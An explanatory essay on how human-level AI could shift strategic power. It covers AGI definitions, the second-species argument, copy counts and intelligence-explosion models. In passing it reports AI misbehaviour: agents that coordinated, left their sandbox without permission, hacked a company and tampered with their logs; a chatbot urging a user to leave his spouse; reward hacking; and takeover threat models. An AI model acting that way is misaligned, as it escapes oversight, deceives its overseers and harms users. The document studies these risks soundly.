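# Strategic Consequences of Creating Machine Intelligence Comparable to Humans

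## What human-level machine intelligence and strategic position mean

Human-level machine intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable people can. If anyone builds it, people will have to live alongside something that can plan, bargain and perhaps fight. Researchers in philosophy, law, economics and international relations have begun to ask whether people and AGI would trade or go to war, whether people could lose their influence without a war, and how much weight to give very good or very bad outcomes when nobody knows how likely they are.

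Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were already writing about the social effects of thinking machines in 1950. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that, in ten years, AGI has gone from idle speculation to something that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within the next ten.

### How high the human level is

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in how capable a system must be. For Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, an AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring an AGI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable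 work, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this definition in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The median adult can't debug an operating system or read a chest X-ray, so a machine could meet the first definition and be unable to do either. None of the three definitions requires consciousness. Salib and Goldstein say explicitly that the term refers to what a system can do, and that an AGI need not be sentient or a person.

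Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, so a program that is superhuman only at Go, such as AlphaGo, doesn't qualify. Genewein and colleagues use a particularly demanding definition. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using only 2010 technology. It would do so on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from winning by building a superintelligence first. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AGI could take over the research that improves AI.

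These two labels describe parts of a continuum. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal intelligence score that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle simulate, giving more weight to tasks with a shorter complete description. Nobody can compute this score exactly, but it shows that "human level" is a region on a long scale, and that a machine could pass through this region without anyone being able to say exactly when.

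### Comparable does not mean similar

An AI that equals a capable accountant still differs greatly from a human one. Its owner can copy it along with its memory, so the copy has all the skills the original took years to acquire. The owner can also halt it for a month and resume it where it stopped, restore it from a backup, or move it to another computer. Extra hardware lets it think faster or follow many lines of thought at once. Copies can also pool what they learn, which Genewein and colleagues describe doing by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each copy.

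The owner of an AI can also retrain it to change its priorities, though present methods don't guarantee the result. An employer who dislikes an employee's priorities can argue, offer more pay or dismiss the employee. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the law today treats an AI system as property, which the owner may alter, restrict or delete, and the authorities would back the owner against anyone who interfered.

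AI also depends on chips and electricity. A copied AI does nothing until someone gives it a computer to run on, and all but one of the advantages in the last two paragraphs grow with the amount of computing power available. People currently build, guard and repair this industrial infrastructure, and its owners can switch off the power. People have physical needs too, but no one can stop everyone at once by cutting the power to some buildings. Genewein and colleagues add that biological brains may be more energy efficient, and that digital systems need converters, sensors and machinery to act on the physical world.

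### Misalignment and strategic position

Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers or users intended. It arises easily because engineers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, which shapes the systems' goals indirectly instead of specifying them.

Salib and Goldstein give two small examples of misalignment with different causes. In one, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to pilot a boat in a racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race, because the researchers had rewarded the wrong thing. In the other, an AI in a simple grid world was supposed to gather apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. When its developers moved it to a world with no monsters, it kept collecting the now useless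 shields. The reward was fine, but the AI had learned to treat a means as an end. Neither case involved malice, and together they show that developers' good intentions are not enough to prevent misalignment. Both are toy cases, though, and they don't settle how badly misaligned a far more capable system would be.

A party's strategic position is its ability to secure what it wants when others oppose it. This differs from intelligence, since a dull king with a loyal army has a stronger position than a chess grandmaster in a prison cell. Position depends on what a party controls, who will side with it, what others need from it, and how easily they can stop it. It is also relative, so a party can gain because its opponents have grown careless or dependent.

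Strategic reasoning links human-level intelligence to strategic position. Salib and Goldstein define it as the ability to anticipate other agents' decisions and to plan with those predictions in mind. They argue that a misaligned AI without this ability would be easy to handle because it wouldn't foresee that people might switch it off. An AI with it might take precautions, such as sending copies of itself elsewhere. One component of strategic reasoning is theory of mind, the psychological term for a grasp of what others believe. In the standard test, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a green cabinet, someone moves it to a blue one while he is out, and the test-taker must predict where Maxi will look. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4, a model now long retired, performed at or above human level on most theory of mind tests.

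It isn't obvious what counts as one party. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a million copies with the same goals are best treated as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. A million AIs working for a million different owners would not be a single decision-maker. Conflict can also arise without misalignment. If two hostile groups of people each built an AI that served them faithfully, the AIs would be in conflict too.

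### Three bands of machine power

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by what would happen if the systems' interests conflicted with people's. People can reliably control a low-power system no matter how sharply their interests conflict. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but an all-out fight could also go badly for it. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to.

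Strategic analysis applies mainly to systems with moderate power, because it studies choices that depend on what someone else will choose. With a low-power system, the owner simply decides. A high-power system would have little reason to care what people decide, since it might need nothing from them and risk nothing by attacking. Only at moderate power does each side have to consider what the other will do, so only there can a threat, a promise, a law or an offer of trade change the result. This makes moderate power the relevant case for Salib and Goldstein, who want to know what law can achieve.

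They describe the middle band as roughly human level "with large error bars in both directions". A system somewhat less intelligent than a person might belong in it, because it could copy itself and work around the clock. A superintelligent system might too, if it still had something to gain from people or something to lose by fighting them. The bands measure a system's power relative to its opposition, so an intelligence test score wouldn't be enough to place a system in a band.

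High power still matters because, if a system ever has it, the system's actions will depend on the goals it already has. People can shape those goals only beforehand, while they can still turn the system off.

### Has AI already reached the human level?

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego think AI already has human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the university, they think this does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking, or superhuman ability. They reason that no individual person has all of these, so it would be unfair to demand them of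 a machine.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest tier is literacy and ordinary conversation. In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, and another San Diego group found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. Chen and colleagues judge that language models had met the conversational and expert standards by early 2026. They say we credit other people with intelligence on weaker evidence than that, and without looking inside their heads.

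In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus reject both the definition and the evidence. They argue that AGI used to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people have since watered the term down to mean high scores on tests, which developers can train for. They also deny that the same output implies the same ability. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often reached the same verdicts as people, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back and the models tended to answer confidently. They add that current systems lack lasting goals of their own, struggle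 with long tasks, and need people to set up and check their work.

Philosophers also objected. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin pointed out that a gigantic look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without any intelligence, so how a machine produces its behaviour matters as well as the behaviour itself. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans, which looks inconsistent.

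Some of these objections matter much more than others for strategy. Maudlin may well be right about intelligence, but an opponent that made every right move from a look-up table would be as hard to beat as one that understood the game. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further than any of the critics above and argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would have to be copied. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle how much power a machine could have without general intelligence.

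Chen and colleagues concede that present models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. The comparison is a decent defence of the claim that the models are intelligent, but it also implies that they have no strategic position of their own, because a system without lasting goals has no interests to secure.

Machine abilities have advanced since that exchange, and as of December 2026 the strongest models do things that few living people could. They have constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Genewein and colleagues also cite the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. Yet similar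 models still fail on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, those five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Adversaries can also still manipulate frontier systems, as Rendall and colleagues note, and this is a serious weakness in any system that has to withstand opponents in a conflict.

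The exam doesn't prove that people are more reliable than models. Kelly and colleagues gave the original question in each family to four people and kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Even on those, individuals were right just 90.8% of the time, and the best models beat that on a single try. If a person's slips were independent, someone with that accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only about one time in five. This is only a rough check, because real slips aren't independent and Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the repeated version. The clearer finding is that people and models fail on different kinds of questions. Across 19 categories in the larger pool of candidate questions, the ones that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. For example, models almost always got logical deduction right, where people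 did worst, but had trouble counting objects, which people found easy. A single "human level" is an awkward description of such uneven abilities, which is part of why the argument over AGI continues.

None of this establishes which band of power today's systems are in. Salib and Goldstein class them as low-power because people can switch them off. In spring 2026, they judged that frontier models could break into some computer systems but could not take down the American power grid unaided, design and manufacture a new bird flu, or fly drones for weeks to carry out assassinations. They already knew of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from public release that April because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. After the Linux results, their judgement about hacking is probably the most out of date.

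## The argument from a second intelligent species

The second species argument holds that people who build machines smarter than themselves will end up where gorillas are now, with a future that depends on the choices of a more capable species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki entry by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, lays the argument out in steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

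1. Humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. Machines will surpass humans in those abilities.
3. Therefore humans will lose control of the future, and with it most of what they value.

Dominance here means that when people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it. The conclusion combines two claims, that people will lose control and that they will lose most of what they value as a result. The first could be true without the second.

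### From Turing to Carlsmith

The worry is older than the comparison with gorillas. Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this could happen. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would start an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he called it the last invention people need ever make only on the condition that it was "docile enough" to tell them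 how to keep it under control.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. In a talk the next year, he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals hadn't flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better.

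Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and the future of gorillas now depends entirely on what people allow. The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside substantially more intelligent machines. Russell told senators in 2023 that he had spent about a decade on how to keep power permanently over entities that will become more powerful than people (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

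The phrase "second species" comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo found the argument plausible but thought its usual form relied on vague concepts. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), called the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight" and used it as background to a longer argument with a rough probability for each step. He still likes the short version, and in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) he reduced it to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans and the conclusion "That's scary."

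### Do people dominate because of their brains?

Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but AI Impacts points out that elephants don't dominate moths in any obvious sense. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Across most of the animal kingdom, greater intelligence doesn't seem to bring control over other species. Humans are the one clear exception, which is weak evidence for a general law.

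It's also unclear which cognitive abilities matter. Calculators are better at arithmetic than any person, but that gives them no power over people. The writer Kevin Kelly has argued that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean much. Russell replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, and still survive only because people let them. So one species can dominate another without being better on every dimension. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it leaves open which dimensions matter.

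The most serious objection is that human power comes from culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and institutions that people pass on and add to. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he has what generations of people have worked out since her time, and because banks and phones let him deal with millions of strangers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, and conclude that people are powerful because of their technology. Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*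 (2018), imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy, at least at first.

The objection works well against one version of the fear, in which a single machine slightly smarter than a person quickly outdoes everyone. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine twice as clever as von Neumann is unlikely to build better weapons than a whole society can.

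Accumulated culture is a weaker explanation of why people dominate gorillas. Gorillas have had as long as people to accumulate culture but have accumulated very little. Language, teaching and careful imitation all depend on the brain, so the difference between the species may still be cognitive, even if a lone human without an education would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On this reading, people crossed a threshold that elephants and chimpanzees did not, and the first premise should be that humans dominate because they can build up knowledge together.

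Machines don't have to start from the Stone Age either. They can read much of what people have written down, and Grace guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating with each other. Machines could probably also pick up unwritten knowledge, such as habits that people copy from each other or the know-how that engineers build into a factory, if they were given the same opportunities as people. Those opportunities matter because what a person can do with society's knowledge depends heavily on whether anyone employs, pays or listens to them. A machine that can't own anything, and whose earnings go to its owner, could do brilliant work for years without gaining any power from it. The culture objection therefore implies that machines' place in society matters at least as much as their intelligence.

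*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges the premise from another side. It argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that has threatened the survival of the species that has it, and that it did so quickly, since *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old. Human dominance may be brief, but that would do little to help gorillas, since humans could ruin other species before ruining themselves.

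### Will machines surpass people?

Nobody has shown that human brains are near a limit. Carlsmith lists their constraints: a brain has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and its signals travel at most a few hundred metres a second. Computer chips run billions of cycles a second, and optical signals travel at the speed of light. These figures make it hard to believe that evolution reached the maximum possible intelligence, though they don't prove that machines will think better, because a fast machine can still run a bad program.

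Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would give AI much advantage over people. They think AI can far outperform people in few real tasks, as it has in chess, because human limits are rarely severe enough. They cite election forecasting, where chance limits anyone's accuracy and they think trained people are already close to that limit, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be the more intelligent of the two.

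Mathematics now looks like another exception alongside chess, given the proofs that AI produced in 2026. Also, a person with an AI assistant is a match for another AI only if the assistant is on the person's side, and part of the second species argument is that AI systems may not be on people's side.

### A species that people design

People choose what AI systems learn from, which behaviour to reward and which systems to release, whereas gorillas did nothing to shape human beings. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters more than the objections about mice. Bostrom also grants that people have the advantage of moving first.

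In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, warns against predicting what a technology will be like from the range of possible designs. Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but aeroplanes don't fly with open windows, because engineers don't pick designs at random. In the same way, the fact that most conceivable minds would be dangerous is only weak evidence about the minds that a careful process would produce. Garfinkel adds that if progress is gradual, people will probably see small failures before large ones and have time to respond.

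AI developers can't read a system's goals off its billions of adjustable numbers the way engineers can see whether a window is open. Like AI training, natural selection shaped organisms by rewarding results. It favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith finds such analogies between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering".

AI also differs from every past species in what it learns from. Language models train on human writing, so they start out much closer to people than an alien would. Grace argues that a system might learn human values about as well as image generators have learned human faces, which they almost never draw without a nose. The comparison gives some reason to think a machine can learn what people value, but it doesn't settle whether the machine will act on what it has learned.

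Russell sees a danger in the same training. People write to win votes, sell products or persuade someone to marry them, and a model that imitates their writing may acquire these goals. His example is a 2023 conversation in which an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, urged the journalist Kevin Roose at length to leave his wife. Russell thinks something in the conversation triggered a "marry me" mode, and that different conversations could trigger inconsistent goals. Goals that disappear when a conversation ends are a poor basis for a rival species, but no one would choose to have a more powerful system inherit human ambition and jealousy.

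Machines also depend on people at first for chips, electricity and authority, such as access to a bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control, and they would focus on blocking the first. Gorillas never had this option because they never controlled how much authority humans had.

### What gorillas, Neanderthals and conquest can show

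Gorillas are the clearest case of one species losing control to another, and humans didn't need to hate them for this to happen. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) similarly notes that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and that they hunted the sea mink to extinction without intending to. A machine could likewise do great harm simply because its goals differ from people's. But gorillas can't bargain, pass laws or inspect a human brain, so they are a poor guide to what a weaker party could do if it foresaw the problem.

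Neanderthals are closer to the case of two parties with comparable minds. They made complex tools, hunted large animals and had brains about as large as modern humans'. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans began spreading through their territory. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and candidates include competition with modern humans, a changing climate and the fragility of small, scattered populations. The two groups also interbred, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. The episode shows that a group can vanish alongside another of roughly similar ability, but nobody knows whether greater intelligence was the reason.

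European conquest involved no difference in intelligence, since Spaniards and Aztecs belonged to the same species and had equally good brains. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He had steel, guns and horses, but he also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who wanted the Aztecs defeated, and smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population. The example is useless as evidence for the first premise, and if anything it supports the culture objection. It is still the most instructive of the three as a warning, because the Spaniards ended up in charge even though they were few, far from home and dependent on local people for food, information and most of their fighters. They succeeded because the people they depended on were divided. Dependence on humans might restrain machines just as little if some humans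 had reasons to help them.

Conquest wasn't inevitable, however. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept much of their land independent for more than three centuries after the Spanish arrived. Historians also know most about the encounters that ended in conquest, so the famous cases make it look more certain than it was. And many conquered peoples survived and later recovered some of what they had lost, whereas the Neanderthals and the sea mink went extinct.

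### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, asks whether it would be enough for machines to try to do what people wanted if the gap in ability were very large. He can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants had aligned humans with their interests, in terms of the ants' own concepts, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans. He assumes that each kind of alignment works as designed, and asks whether the ants should be happy with it.

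In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study anything else, so they don't know what to do when a disease arrives. The humans in the second group have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ants to have more to kill. The racing-game AI that circled in a lagoon failed in much the same way. Conitzer adds that the ants could neither have predicted the farms nor understood them afterwards.

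The next three memoirs add restrictions to prevent such surprises, and in each a fungus destroys many colonies. One group of humans is allowed to study in its spare time but to act only in the old ways, so it identifies the fungus but can only keep building bridges. Another is allowed only to give the ants information, an approach Conitzer compares with proposals for AI that just answers questions. This group can point out food and predators but can't explain infection. A third is allowed to act on its theories, but only through actions the ants would recognise. It leads infected ants away from the colony but isn't allowed to use the antifungal that would have saved the rest.

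In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the anthill and other things sacred to ants. They fill the galaxy with laboratories for protecting the ants, who stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a right answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

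The memoirs suggest that the ants can keep real control over decisions only by limiting humans to what the ants can understand, which would lose them most of the help that humans could give. Conitzer concludes that aligning a vastly superior AI well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning it would require answers to all the main problems of philosophy. One of these is whether there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover. If there are, people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to it, though they might not like what it discovered.

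Unlike ants, people have language, science and the ability to ask for an explanation, and a machine could spend years teaching them. Conitzer considers the possibility that people will always be able to follow AI with effort and help. He isn't convinced, and offers quantum physics as a hint that human understanding may have limits. He finds it more realistic that dangerous AI will at first be far ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others, and accepts that ordinary alignment research may suit that case well. The thought experiment therefore applies to what machines about as capable as people might build or become, and has little bearing on those machines themselves.

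It also separates the two claims in the argument's conclusion, because the ants in the last memoir have lost control of their future but may be doing very well.

### From analogy to argument

The comparison with other species is enough to justify caution about building anything more capable than people, since being there first didn't protect the gorillas or the Aztecs and the absence of malice didn't protect the sea mink. It isn't enough to predict the result, and the argument's defenders mostly don't claim that it is. When time allows, Carlsmith adds to his short version that if superintelligent AIs end up pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, people won't be able to stop them. The comparison with gorillas can't establish that AIs would pursue such goals or that people would be unable to stop them, so both claims need other support.

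Ngo reformulated the argument as four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned; and they will gain control of humanity's future. He argues that there is a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. The four claims do not refer to animals, and the second and third concern goals, where the comparison with species is least informative. Some thinkers try to address this gap with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources.

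Others expect people to lose their place without any clash of goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found six speakers who argued that AI would make humans obsolete and become a successor species, with people as a biological bottleneck that is no longer needed. The gorilla problem covers both a fight over control and a gradual loss of relevance, which call for different evidence and different precautions.

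## How machines equal to one person could outmatch humanity

One machine as capable as one person would pose little threat to eight billion people. But the computers that trained it could run many copies of it, and the copies could think faster than people, work as a team and do the research that leads to better machines. Together, they might outmatch humanity. Parts of this argument need only simple arithmetic, but others depend on estimates that could easily be wrong.

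### Counting the copies

Language models learn from text that engineers split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading or writing one with a finished model, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Hardware that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds could therefore handle about 3D/T tokens per second once training was over. If each copy needs s tokens per second to think at a human pace, the number of copies that could run at once is

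N = 3D / (T × s)

If a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the hardware used to train it could then run about 1.04 million copies at 10 tokens per second each. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because a model twice as large needs about twice as much compute both to train and to run.

The formula assumes that chips are equally efficient at training a model and at running it, but in practice the number of copies depends heavily on how much text each one has to process at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. At 10 tokens per second per copy, that is enough for between 50 million and two billion copies worldwide. The formula also leaves out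 any chips that a company owns beyond those it used for training, and 10 tokens per second is only a guess at the speed of human thought.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) avoid that guess in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by measuring work instead of speed. They estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from two million to 200 million. This assumes that a machine as good as an expert would need about as much computing power as today's models. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the estimate would fall to 200,000.

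Even a million copies would be a tiny addition to the human population. By working all 168 hours of the week, they could do as much as about four million people on a 40-hour week, which is still less than the population of many cities. They would matter much more in fields where few people work. Chan and colleagues note that the leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so a million equally good ones would transform AI research long before they made any difference to farming or construction.

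A developer also pays to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that this creates increasing returns, because doubling the computing power for running a model doubles the number of copies that can run, and more computing power for training can make each copy more efficient. In its example, doing both quadruples output. Whoever has the most chips could therefore have an advantage larger than their share of chips suggests.

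### Speed and teamwork

In principle, an owner could use the same chips to run 20,000 copies at fifty times human speed instead of a million at human speed. Speed helps with problems where each step depends on the last, which extra workers can't speed up much. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at fifty times human thinking speed. Each copy would do almost a year's thinking in a week.

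However, a lot of valuable knowledge comes from experience, which takes time. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. Running a large company requires relationships, trust and a memory of past crises. Copies could pool what they learn, but they can't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet. Ord guesses that a superintelligence could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become competent in senior jobs, depending on the job.

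Copies would also have to work together. Human organisations lose a lot of effort to rivalry and mistrust, and copies of one model might have less of both. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 suggests that copies can organise themselves without help. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of the company's AI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation. Instead, they communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

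Copies of an AI don't always make a good team, though. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to prioritize either patient safety or cost.

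Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

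Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, though they explained the news results much less well. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

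This experiment measured which goal the teams favoured, so it doesn't show that teams of copies are weak, and it covered only Anthropic's models. Still, it is evidence against treating a million copies as one mind just because they started out identical. That is limited comfort to anyone worried about a conflict, because appointing a leader fixed much of the problem, and copies that wanted to coordinate could appoint one too.

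### When AI does the research

If the copies work on AI itself, their number and quality could grow with their own discoveries. Whether this produces an intelligence explosion depends on whether the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Let A be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour. A common model from the economics of innovation says that

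growth rate of A = k × A⁻ᵇ × Lᵃ

Here k is a constant, and a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is less than 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A measures how efficiently software uses chips, doubling A allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power, and the equation becomes

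growth rate of A = k × Cᵃ × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A only if a is greater than b. If a and b are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If a is smaller, automation may give research a large initial boost, but growth then slows.

Chan and colleagues use values of 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b, the averages from a study of three subfields of AI. With these values, each doubling of A would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

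These figures are very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for the ratio of a to b includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. A value of 1.40 for a is also odd, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. A likely source of error, according to Chan and colleagues, is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from chips. Software research could also stall if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

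More chips could keep the process going if software research stalls. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what happens if AI also takes over chip design and eventually the building of chip factories. The table gives their rough estimates, which leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for software improvements.

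| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI technology | AI research and chip design | Many months to make new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full stack | AI research, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

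The type most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest to start. Because training runs take three months, Davidson and colleagues also doubt the older idea that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such delays matter more than the standard equation implies. In that equation, A becomes infinite on a definite date when a is greater than b. Nobody takes this literally, but it encourages people to imagine a sudden leap at the end. Ord replaces smooth growth with separate rounds, in which each AI system helps to build the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so A can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. A could become infinite only if the rounds shrank quickly enough towards zero length.

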